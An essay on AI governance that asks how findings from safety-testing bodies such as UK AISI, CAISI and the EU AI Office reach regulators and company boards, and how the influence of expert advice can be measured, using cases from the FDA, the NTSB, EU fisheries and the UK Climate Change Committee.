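# Expert Bodies and Decision-Makers in AI Governance: How Safety Knowledge Reaches Those with Power

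## What separates bodies that produce knowledge from bodies that decide

Much of AI governance, the laws, institutions and company practices that try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used, relies on expertise. Government institutes, scientific panels, non-profit evaluators and university groups test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems, and report what they find. Ministers, regulators and company directors then decide whether to act. Few organisations do both jobs, so experts usually have to pass their findings on to the people who can act on them.

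Safety knowledge sometimes barely reaches the people who decide. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The department also houses a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially abbreviated CAISSI since a renaming in autumn 2026). According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. By the article's account, the outcome came from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. This comes from one outlet and rests partly on unnamed sources. The Commerce Department can legally block a model without testing it, and nobody in the federal government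 or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the people who run the tests.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff. Its testers found several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic listed in the system card (the developer's report on tests and safeguards) for Mythos and Fable, but they could not have stopped the release either.

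### The two kinds of body, and the powers between them

A *knowledge-making body* is an organisation whose main output is evidence or analysis. A *decision-making body* is an organisation or office that can bind others or settle an outcome, such as a regulator, a minister or a company board. An *advisory body* is a knowledge-making body that gives findings or recommendations to a decision-maker who is free to reject them. Most expert bodies in AI governance are advisory.

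Between knowing and deciding lie several forms of power:

- *Providing information.* UK AISI, for instance, compared open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and found that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A minister can do as much or as little with that as she likes.
- *Recommending.* The expert adds what ought to happen. Ignoring a public recommendation costs a politician more than ignoring a private one, and more again under a *duty to respond*, a rule that obliges the decision-maker to answer publicly without having to agree.
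- *Setting the agenda.* Someone chooses what to measure. An institute that tests for cyber-attack skills and never looks at, say, emotional dependence on chatbots will fill the minister's desk with cyber findings.
- *Withholding approval.* A medicine stays off the market until the regulator signs. The Trump administration did something similar in 2026 when it delayed, and then approved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.
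- *Imposing penalties.* Fines and orders usually come after the event, though the prospect of them works earlier.

Anyone with evidence and an audience can inform, recommend or shape an agenda. Approval and penalties generally need a law behind them.

Legal power is a poor guide to *influence*, meaning how much a finding changes what a decision-maker would otherwise have done. An adviser with no legal powers may change a prime minister's mind. Scientists at a powerful regulator have no influence if they only ever confirm what its head has already decided.

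### Where the distinction comes from

The standard statement of the difference between producing knowledge and making decisions comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. By the early 1980s US federal agencies had spent years in bitter disputes over formaldehyde in home insulation, saccharin and asbestos, and critics charged that policy considerations were influencing the science. Congress ordered a study of, among other questions, whether to separate risk analysis from regulatory decisions and whether one organisation should assess risks for all the agencies.

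The committee's answer, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), began from two definitions. *Risk assessment* is the use of facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. *Risk management* is the weighing of policy options and the choice among them, and it brings in engineering, economics, social concerns and politics. The committee broke assessment down into four steps:

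1. Hazard identification: does the chemical cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of harm change with the amount?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of it reaches people?
4. Risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

In AI, determining whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen is part of risk assessment, while deciding whether to release the model, and whether to add extra safeguards if so, is part of risk management.

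The 1983 report recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding how to regulate them, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. The committee wanted written assessments to keep scientific findings and the judgments behind them apart from the political and economic reasons for a rule. It thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain data, which reorganisation would not fix. It also thought that assessors outside the agency would respond less well to what regulators needed and when they needed it, and that assessors and regulators have to communicate in both directions. The committee acknowledged that its evidence was limited. It had compared agencies with different arrangements and found no clear advantage for any of them, and it called predictions about reorganisation unavoidably a matter of judgment.

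The definitions remained in use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes in its own history of the subject that it built the principles of the report, commonly called the "Red Book", into its practice.

### Jasanoff's objection

At each step of a risk assessment, the evidence is incomplete, and someone has to choose how to fill the gap. The committee behind the 1983 report conceded that these choices may involve policy as well as science, and called them "risk assessment policy". Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, based her objection on this concession.

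*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (1992) uses as its example the agency's attempt to determine which chemicals cause cancer. The law required EPA to prevent harm, so it could not wait for human deaths and turned to animal studies. But laboratories give rats high doses, while people are exposed to low ones. Assessors need a mathematical curve to estimate the risk at low doses, and the available data often don't show which curve is right. EPA adopted one as its default and reserved the right to decide when to depart from it. Industry critics wanted looser assumptions, while environmental and labour groups mostly defended the cautious ones.

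The EPA tried to settle the argument by spelling out its reasoning. It had seven principles for identifying carcinogens when it moved against the pesticide DDT in 1972, and seventeen by 1975. By 1985 the White House science office had issued thirty-one. Each new principle gave opponents more to contest. Jasanoff writes that by the middle of the decade, the divisions among scientists over cancer risk looked remarkably like the divisions in environmental politics.

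Her explanation is that a fact in ordinary research becomes a building block for other facts, and other scientists test it by trying to build on it, whereas a regulatory fact leads to a policy decision. Scientists do not return to it later, so its standing depends entirely on how it was produced. Her earlier *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987) describes the resulting cycle, in which opponents take the scientific claims apart during rule-making and the regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case. *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a summary of her own work, concludes more generally that advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy during the advisory process, and that it does not exist beforehand.

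AI testing has the same gaps. A tester must decide how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks a capability. If she writes that a model gives "no meaningful help" to an attacker, she has decided how much help is meaningful, and a more cautious colleague with the same data could write the opposite. So the objection is right that assessments contain such choices. But I do not think it shows that the distinction is useless, because it still matters who makes these choices and whether anyone else can see them.

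Two of Jasanoff's own examples show officials who wanted a certain answer picking the experts, once to support more regulation and once to support less. In 1977, EPA faced a hostile subcommittee of its Science Advisory Board over a proposed ozone standard, and asked a different panel, led by a scientist known to favour stricter controls, to ratify it. In 1981, the agency defended its decision not to regulate formaldehyde by citing a "science court" made up mostly of industry experts and its own staff.

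### Organisations that answer to both sides

If nobody can permanently fix the line between producing knowledge and making decisions, an organisation may be able to manage it day by day. The political scientist David Guston introduced the term *boundary organisations* for this idea. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), he worried that a boundary people can redraw at will may threaten some important values and interests, so something has to stabilise it.

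*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for a boundary organisation. It creates things that scientists and policy people can each use for their own purposes (a patent, for instance, gives a scientist priority and a politician a measure of research output). Both groups take part in its work, often with professional mediators. It is also separately accountable to each group.

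The argument depends mostly on the last criterion. When a principal delegates a task, the agent may know things the principal does not and may do things the principal cannot see. If an agent has two principals who want different things, each has a reason to watch for favours to the other. The workshop's first example was the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry jointly fund to support and review research on air pollution. A carmaker that dislikes one of the institute's results cannot easily dismiss it as the regulator's science, because carmakers helped pay for it.

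The participants had five case studies and described the exercise as a plausibility check rather than a test of how well this works. They also recalled the Office of Technology Assessment, which had earned respect as a politically neutral adviser to Congress. Its neutrality did not protect it in 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished it, mainly to show that the party was serious about cutting spending.

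UK AISI partly fits the description. It brings researchers from AI companies and universities into a government department, and outsiders use its results. But as a directorate of that department, it formally answers to ministers and has no equivalent obligation to the scientific community.

### Salience, credibility, legitimacy

Decision-makers ignore plenty of sound research, and the best-known account of why comes from environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argues that attempts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information at the same time. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines these qualities more fully.

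*Salience* is relevance to a choice that somebody faces. Before planting, a farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. *Credibility* is whether the user believes that the information meets scientific standards. Most users cannot check this, so they rely on signs such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. *Legitimacy* is whether the user thinks the process was fair and took account of people like them.

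Credibility, salience and legitimacy are all judgments by an audience, so two ministers can disagree about whether the same report is credible. Cash and colleagues hold that falling short on any one of the three can make the whole effort fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment largely failed on salience because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had problems with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries complained that scientists and perspectives from the third world were missing.

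The usefulness of expert advice can also conflict with its apparent independence. If officials are involved early, the experts will ask more useful questions, but the science may look political. Excluding officials avoids that appearance, but the experts may then answer a question nobody asked.

The framework has decent support as a description. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on volcanic warnings, reports that the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. The framework is weaker as a tool for prediction. The working paper asserts that thresholds exist but does not specify them, and because the qualities depend on the audience's perception, people can explain any failure afterward by saying that one was missing. CAISI's tests of Anthropic's model, for example, covered the right model at about the right time, and Transformer reports that the office has some of the strongest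 technical talent in Washington. The White House may not have seen CAISI as legitimate, or the people deciding may have had other priorities and no obligation to read the results. The second explanation concerns power, which none of the three qualities covers.

### Who can find out what, and who can compel whom

The table lists the main bodies as of late 2026. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside both the developer and the regulator that tests models or examines a developer's practices. The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit.

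| Body | What it can find out | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Capabilities and safeguard weaknesses, often before release, where developers agree to give access | Nothing |
| CAISI | Much the same for US models under voluntary agreements, plus tests of foreign models | Nothing |
| EU AI Office and its scientific panel | Documents and model access that the office can demand under the EU's AI Act; the panel can send it a formal warning, a *qualified alert* | The office can pursue safety measures, withdrawal of a model and fines; the panel can compel nothing |
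| US Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department's export-control agency) | What companies disclose in licence applications and investigations | A licence before a controlled item is exported; penalties for breaches |
| US state authorities | Incident reports and published safety policies, where state law requires them, as in California | Civil penalties, through the courts |
| METR and similar evaluators | Whatever a developer agrees to show them, plus what tests of public models reveal | Nothing |
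| Academic groups | What tests of public models and published data reveal | Nothing |
| International panels | What the published research supports, and where experts disagree | Nothing |
| Company boards | Almost anything inside their own company, if directors ask | Delay or cancellation of their own company's releases |

Bodies with no power to make decisions do much of the specialist testing of frontier models outside the companies. The two government institutes at the top of the table were designed without that power.

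### Why the first institutes got no regulatory powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate, safety testing as their central work, and no regulatory powers. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November, when it also hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The US announced its own institute, which later became CAISI, the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Their resources were unequal from the start. When the study appeared, the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

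Araujo and colleagues favor this design mainly for its speed. An agency that hands out money or imposes duties needs elaborate procedures so that the public can see it acts fairly, but such procedures are slow and AI changes quickly. A small research body could skip most of these procedures, avoid the political fights that come with regulating a rich industry, and recruit people who might not have joined a regulator. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on AI safety via debate.

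This is the paper's opinion of what the design achieved. The paper explicitly excludes the question of why the institutes emerged, so its opinion is not evidence of what ministers intended. Another plausible, more mundane explanation is that in November 2023 neither Britain nor the US had a statute on frontier models for a new regulator to enforce.

The institutes had leverage even though they lacked powers. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped them negotiate access, since a company that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. This leverage lasts only as long as companies believe the threat. The institutes also worked closely with the companies whose models they tested, which was productive but gave critics reason to suspect that it might have affected their impartiality. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, closeness to industry made the tests better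 informed at some risk to their legitimacy.

The 1983 committee's warning applies once governments start to make binding decisions about models while the testers work outside the body that decides. It did not apply when the founders put risk assessment outside any regulator, because the committee was asked about taking assessors away from agencies that already regulated chemicals, and in 2023 there was no frontier-AI regulator to take them from.

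### Bodies that do both

The EU's AI Office both evaluates general-purpose models and supervises the companies that provide them. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues doubted that the office would test frontier models without partnering with the British and American institutes, because its resources, talent and access to leading companies were limited. If they were right, the office would depend on institutes with no regulatory powers for some of the knowledge it needs to use its own, which are the clearest of any of these bodies.

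Frontier developers also combine the two roles, more completely than any government does. Their own staff test a model, and their executives and directors decide whether to release it, with full access to the evidence and a large financial interest in the decision.

CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security both sit under the US commerce secretary, but the Mythos and Fable episode suggests that being in the same department makes little difference. Britain has no frontier-AI regulator, yet Transformer judges UK AISI to have more influence across government than CAISI has, and points to personal links. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. She can take a finding to the top of government within an afternoon, but that link will end when she changes jobs.

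A bill drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, not yet introduced when Transformer described it in mid-2026, would direct CAISI to license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

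## How the influence of expert advice is measured

Even under a law like the Obernolte and Trahan bill, auditors could matter if their findings changed what companies do. Influence is the size of that change, and it has a simple formula:

Influence = P(decision, if the decision-maker receives the finding) − P(decision, if she does not)

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed measuring power of any kind as the probability that someone does something when another party tries to get them to do it, minus the probability that they do it otherwise. He used "power" and "influence" interchangeably. In one of his examples, the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting for a tax rise if the president appeals for it on national television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so the president's influence over the vote is 0.3. The result can also be negative. Dahl imagines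 a son who would have stayed home, but who reliably goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. An expert body has negative influence if a government turns against an idea because that body proposed it.

A measure of influence is meaningful only for a specified kind of decision. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their apparent influence between 1946 and 1954, Senators Byrd and Millikin placed high on taxes and low on foreign policy. Similarly, a testing institute might have a lot of influence over which safeguards a company adds to a model and none over the release date.

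Nobody can observe both halves of the formula for a single decision. A minister either read the report or she didn't, so researchers have to infer what would have happened in the other case. Most of the methods below make that inference from imperfect evidence.

### Why agreement is not influence

The easiest way to measure an adviser's influence is to count how often decision-makers do what the adviser recommended. But this includes cases where they would have done the same thing without the advice. Dahl illustrates the problem with a man who stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody thinks he has any power over them. A police officer who directs the same traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on.

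An agency's decision can match an expert committee's advice without being influenced by it, because both may have read the same evidence. If a trial shows that a drug kills patients, the agency would reject it even without the committee's advice.

An adviser may also recommend what it expects the decision-maker to accept. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position in advance and votes however he guesses the majority will vote would top any ranking of influence based on voting records, even though the Senate has power over him. A small advisory body that wants to look effective has a motive to behave the same way.

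Decision-makers may also seek advice to justify a decision they have already made. The EPA seems to have done this in 1977, when it turned to a friendlier panel over its ozone standard.

Counting how often decision-makers follow expert advice can also understate its influence. Suppose a minister plans to allow 40% more fishing than scientists recommend, but allows only 10% more after reading their report. The scientists have changed her decision considerably, but the count will record a failure because she didn't follow their recommendation.

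### An invented example

Suppose a committee votes on 100 applications and an agency then decides each one. These numbers are invented:

| | Agency approves | Agency refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Committee against | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The two bodies agree in 84% of cases, on 66 approvals and 18 refusals. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if the agency never looked at the votes. If the agency picked its 78 approvals at random, both would say yes in 0.70 × 0.78 = 54.6% of cases and both would say no in 0.30 × 0.22 = 6.6%, for a total chance agreement of 61.2%.

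Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, takes this into account. It divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 0 means that a committee and an agency agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. If the committee and the agency each approved 95 of every 100 applications, independently and at random, they would agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

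Kappa cannot show influence, however, because different histories can produce the same table. In one, the agency's staff had decided all 100 cases before the committee met, so the committee had no influence. In another, the agency would have approved 24 of the 30 applications that the committee opposed, but approved only 12 after the votes. The committee's opposition therefore halved the chance of approval, from 0.8 to 0.4. Agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.59 in both histories.

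Comparing approval rates has the same weakness. The agency approved 94% of the applications that the committee backed and 40% of those it opposed, a gap of 54 percentage points. Dahl and his colleagues used a version of this gap to measure senators' influence, because they could not tell from voting records when a senator had done nothing to affect the outcome. But the gap compares favourable advice with unfavourable advice, while the formula requires a comparison with no advice. A "chameleon" committee, which recommends whatever it expects the agency to decide, would therefore still score well.

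### Following the documents

To tell such histories apart, researchers can reconstruct a decision step by step from memos, drafts, minutes and interviews, a method political scientists call *process tracing*. At each step, they ask what the record should contain if the advice mattered, and what it should contain if something else explains the outcome.

Two of the first checks, both from Dahl, are that the adviser acts before the decision-maker and that there is some connection between them. He imagines a corporation whose officials obey every new policy the president announces. An investigator who looks at the timing finds that the head of sales had proposed each one to the president first. For a safety finding, a researcher wants to know when the report arrived, who read it, and what the draft decision looked like on the days before and after. If the decision-makers never received the report,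 it probably didn't influence them. If they quoted it, the case for influence is stronger but still not secure, since officials also quote experts to support choices they made for other reasons.

A British decision on electric cars, still open in November 2026, shows the competing influences that the method has to separate. The UK's zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate requires electric cars to make up a rising share of carmakers' sales. The Climate Change Committee (CCC) is the country's statutory adviser on emissions. According to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026), the industry had lobbied for months to cut the 2030 target from 80% to as low as 50% or 60%. The CCC's chair then wrote to the transport secretary that the country would probably miss its legal climate targets if she weakened the mandate.

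If the target stays at 80%, a simple tally will count the committee's advice as a success, even if ministers never meant to cut the target. If ministers had settled on 60% and the letter led them to choose 70% instead, the tally will count the letter as a failure even though it worked. Only papers from before and after the letter could show which of these happened. Even then, the researcher would have to separate the letter's effect from the effect of everything else that reached the minister, including the carmakers' lobbying.

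Process tracing handles only one decision at a time and produces a judgement about influence rather than a numerical measure. Governments may withhold the documents it needs, and participants have reasons to exaggerate or play down an adviser's part.

A narrower method is to compare draft and final texts. The researcher marks what changed after the advice arrived and checks whether the changes match what the adviser asked for. The method works best when the draft predates the advice, but often the drafters have already talked to the experts.

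EU fishing limits, for example, can be compared with the scientific advice on them. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends how much of each stock boats can safely catch, the European Commission proposes a limit, and ministers from the member states decide. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US non-profit that campaigns against overfishing, compared these stages for 2019. Its *Analysis of Fisheries Council agreement on fishing opportunities in the north-east Atlantic* (2019) found that 25 of the Commission's 77 proposed limits exceeded the scientific advice (32%), as did 45 of the 110 limits in the final agreement (41%).

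Ministers appear to have raised the limits, but the two counts cover different sets of limits, so some of the increase may come from stocks that are only in the second count. Even if both counts covered the same limits, comparing them would only measure how ministers changed the Commission's draft, and would miss any earlier influence the scientists had on the Commission.

### Acceptance rates in four fields

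Most published figures are simple acceptance rates. Four fields have collected them in enough detail to compare:

- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside committees to vote on medicines. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, matched those votes to what the agency did.
- The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes to regulators, companies and others. It gives yearly totals in NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.
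- Griffin Carpenter and colleagues, in *Landing the blame*, compared EU fishing limits with the ICES advice.
- The CCC marks the British government's progress on its recommendations, most recently in the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

| Adviser and decision-maker | Period and sample | What counts as acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees; the FDA | 298 votes from 2010–2021, with outcomes to November 2022 | The agency's action matches the majority vote | 88% |
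| NTSB; whoever receives the recommendation | 76 recommendations that the board closed in 2025 as acceptable or unacceptable | The board judges the response acceptable | 88% |
| ICES; EU fisheries ministers | EU catch limits, 2001–2015 | No cut-off; the study measures the distance between limit and advice | Limits averaged 20% above the advice |
| CCC; UK government | 43 recommendations from June 2025, assessed to May 2026 | The committee sees good or moderate progress | 49% |

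The FDA and the NTSB both have a figure of 88%, but this is a coincidence because the two were measured differently. Outside researchers compared advisory votes at the FDA with the agency's decisions. The NTSB judges for itself whether a response to its recommendation is acceptable. It leaves out recommendations that are still open, so a regulator that delays for a decade can stay out of the figure for that long. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations and closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable. Many of those it closed must have dated from earlier years.

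The CCC's rate depends heavily on how much progress counts. It found good progress on 8 recommendations, moderate progress on 13, "some but insufficient progress" on 17 and none on 4, and thought it too early to judge the remaining one. The rate is 19% if only good progress counts and 88% if any progress does. The UK government rated itself higher, saying in its reply to the previous year's report that it was acting or partially acting on all 35 recommendations.

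So the rates cannot be used to rank the four advisers, but they are more useful for testing explanations. Each field has a feature that might explain its result, and if that explanation is right, it should also fit the results in the other three fields.

### Public votes

FDA advisory committee meetings are open to the public by law and usually end in a vote on the question the agency is about to decide. The vote does not bind the agency, but publicly overruling it can be embarrassing. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a committee voted almost unanimously against it, the decision damaged the agency's reputation.

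The agreement is well above chance. Daval and colleagues do not report a kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts for first-time approvals. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 drugs with a favourable vote and 20 of the 60 with an unfavourable one. That is 88% agreement, compared with 62% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.68.

There are three possible explanations when an agency's decisions match its advisory committees' votes: the committees persuade the agency, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency organises them to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* provides some evidence on the third. It examined 88 meetings at which about half the participants were temporary members. If the FDA picked temporary members for their views, their votes should match its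 decisions more often than permanent members' votes do. They did match more often (87.5% compared with 80.7%), but a gap that small could easily be chance.

An agency can also keep its rate of agreement with its advisory committees high by skipping the meetings where it expects them to disagree, but the committees then have less influence over its decisions as a whole. The FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, takes the decline as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. Daval and colleagues are more cautious, and mention the cost of meetings, the pandemic and the agency's other sources of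 information.

Even disagreements are hard to interpret. One year after the votes, the FDA had followed 85% of favourable votes on new drugs and 88% of unfavourable ones. By late 2022 the figures were 97% and 67%. Companies had gone on gathering data in the meantime, and the median approval after an unfavourable vote came 700 days later, so the gap may not reflect a bias towards approval. In one case a committee voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial had finished, and the FDA waited for the results before approving it. Counting approvals after unfavourable votes would make this a disagreement, although the FDA did what the committee had asked.

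Public votes do not explain much about whether decision-makers follow advice once other fields are included. The NTSB, ICES and the CCC all publish their advice. ICES advice is also as specific as any vote, because the scientists name a maximum catch before ministers set the limit. Yet *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*, an analysis of limits from 2001 to 2019, found that six in ten were above the advice.

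One difference may be who has to answer for the decision. The FDA alone decides on a drug, whereas EU ministers negotiate together, and Pew Charitable Trusts complains in *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice* (2020) that the process is opaque. Perhaps publicity puts pressure only on decision-makers the public can identify. The four fields are consistent with that idea, but comparing them is not a proper test of it.

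### Published verdicts

The NTSB publishes its assessment of each response to its recommendations and reports it to Congress. An earlier version of the law, *49 USC 1117*, required an annual report listing the board's recommendations and the observed response to each. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the current version also requires a list of recommendations made to the transportation secretary or the Coast Guard that ended in an unacceptable status, with explanations from both sides.

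This could shame recipients into acting. The board's long-run record is good: AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reports a success rate of almost 82%, by the board's own account, at a time when it had issued about 12,100 recommendations. (The total has since passed 15,800.)

The best test of the explanation is to compare how different regulators respond to the NTSB, because the adviser and its publicity stay the same while the recipient changes. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), an article on Trains.com, describes a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations. The aviation regulator's record is better but mixed. *Up in the Air*, by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center, found that the board had marked nearly a quarter of its recommendations to that agency since 2000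 as closed with unacceptable action, or as superseded by a new recommendation after another crash. These are journalists' counts, and they use different definitions from the board's 88%. Still, if publishing verdicts were enough to secure action, the rail regulator should have acted on far more than 6% of the recommendations.

In climate policy and fisheries, too, governments often don't follow expert advice even when their record is scored. The UK's Climate Change Committee (CCC) publishes its assessments, and finds good or moderate progress on only about half its recommendations. Campaign groups score fisheries decisions every year, and EU ministers continued to set catch limits above the scientific advice.

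The content of the recommendations may matter more. Many of the NTSB's are narrow and technical, such as one that led to improved inspection criteria in the maintenance guidance for a small aircraft, the DHC-3. Bigger requests are harder to get adopted. After an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued 50 recommendations. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) insisted that all of them must be carried out. One would require aircraft to carry equipment that, in simulations, could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision. According to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, the House and Senate had still not reconciled their two safety bills in July 2026.

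### The duty to respond

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the Climate Change Committee (CCC) to report to Parliament on progress and the government to reply. Ministers presented the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025), for example, under section 37 of the Act. Replies on emissions address the recommendations in a table. In the large-print edition of the reply to the 2025 emissions report, the answers from central departments run to about 110 pages. The committee then assesses the results the following June.

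The duty produces answers, but whether it leads to action is less clear. The Climate Change Committee (CCC) had asked for a comprehensive programme to take public buildings off fossil fuels. A year later it recorded no progress and noted that the existing scheme was ending. The Act lets the government choose other policies, and the CCC writes that it welcomes alternatives that cut emissions by as much. In many areas, though, it found that ministers had neither followed its recommendation nor proposed an alternative.

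Some of the successes may have had little to do with the recommendations. The committee saw good progress on expanding low-carbon electricity, but its 2025 recommendation came too late to be the source of that policy, because the government was already pursuing a "Clean Energy Superpower Mission" when it answered the previous year's report. Earlier CCC advice might have been the source, but a table of annual marks cannot show whether it was. The committee's formal advice on the UK's emissions targets is more likely to have influenced policy, although accepting a distant target may also be easier than paying for heat pumps now. The government accepted the committee's headline proposal for 2038 to 2042, and Parliament passed the target into law, as reported in Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

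Comparison with the other fields offers at most modest evidence that a duty to respond helps. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the Commission often proposes fishing limits above the ICES advice without fully explaining how it arrived at them. Fisheries also have a poor record, which fits the theory that having to explain decisions helps. But Congress collects explanations in the NTSB's case, and the NTSB's results still differ greatly between recipients. None of the four sources compares the same decision-maker before and after it acquired a duty to respond, which would be a much better test.

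The stronger argument for the duty is that it creates a dated, item-by-item record of what the adviser asked for and what the government promised, so outsiders can compare the two. In November 2026, the House of Commons ESNZ Committee, which oversees energy and net-zero policy, criticised the government for failing to act on the CCC's recommendations. MPs can do that more easily when the recommendations and the replies are both public.

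A reply of "acting or partially acting" can cover almost anything. A government would have less room to be vague if it had to accept each recommendation, reject it with reasons or name an alternative, especially if the adviser checked the result a year later. This would take staff time, and advisers might start to write recommendations that are easy to accept, which would raise their acceptance rates.

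### Economic opposition

The most natural explanation for the poor record is that fishing limits directly cost an organised industry money, and ministers negotiate them with that industry watching. Ministers also seem to follow the advice least when it would cost fleets the most. For 2020, scientists advised zero catches or no targeted fishing for 15 of the limits, and ministers set all 15 above the advice, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Analysis of Fisheries Council agreement on fishing opportunities in the north-east Atlantic* (2020).

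Weak data may also partly explain why limits exceed the advice. Of the 51 limits that did so that year, 35 were for stocks on which ICES had limited data and gave precautionary advice. Ministers may find such advice less credible, or it may just be easier to dispute.

Opposition also fails to explain the change over time, because the fishing industry was still there as the average excess fell from 39% to 10% between 2001 and 2019. In a separate series on a subset of limits, ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2023* found that the share above the advice fell from 48% in 2020 to 25% in 2023, and *Taking stock 2024* called the following year's limits a further improvement overall. The EU's legal deadline of 2020 for ending overfishing may have contributed, as may Brexit, which changed who was negotiating.

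In FishSec's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* (2025), campaigners argue that shortcomings in ICES's approach to giving advice contribute to overfishing, and that what ICES is asked to advise on shapes its advice. If so, part of the gap between catch limits and advice could close because the advice moved closer to the limits.

Climate policy fits the explanation reasonably well. Several of the recommendations on which the CCC saw little or no progress would need public money or impose costs on industry. Carmakers face fines of £12,000 per vehicle under the electric-car mandate, and their trade body blames it for billions in discounts. But the mandate has stayed in place for several years despite these costs, and the CCC considers road transport one of the areas where the government's plans are most credible.

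Economic pressure is a weaker explanation for the FDA's decisions on medicines. Companies want their drugs approved, so this pressure should make the agency more willing to overrule an unfavourable vote than a favourable one. One year after the votes, it had overruled both kinds about equally often. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues, covering 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA was more often stricter than its advisers when the two disagreed. In the smaller categories of Daval and colleagues' own study, the FDA declined a safety measure that its committee wanted in three cases, but in two others it requested the withdrawal of approved uses of a cancer drug that the committee had voted to keep.

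Of the four explanations, cost to an organised interest fits the most evidence, but it does not explain why the FDA resists pressure from such interests better than fisheries ministers do. One reason may be that a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so the company has to produce evidence.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Acceptance rates from other fields cannot be applied directly to AI testing. The FDA's 88% comes from hundreds of votes on similar yes-or-no questions. AI testers mostly report what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, without recommending a decision. They often give their findings to the developer in confidence, so outsiders cannot count them. A frontier developer also makes only a handful of major release decisions a year. With ten decisions, one going the other way would shift the agreement rate by ten percentage points.

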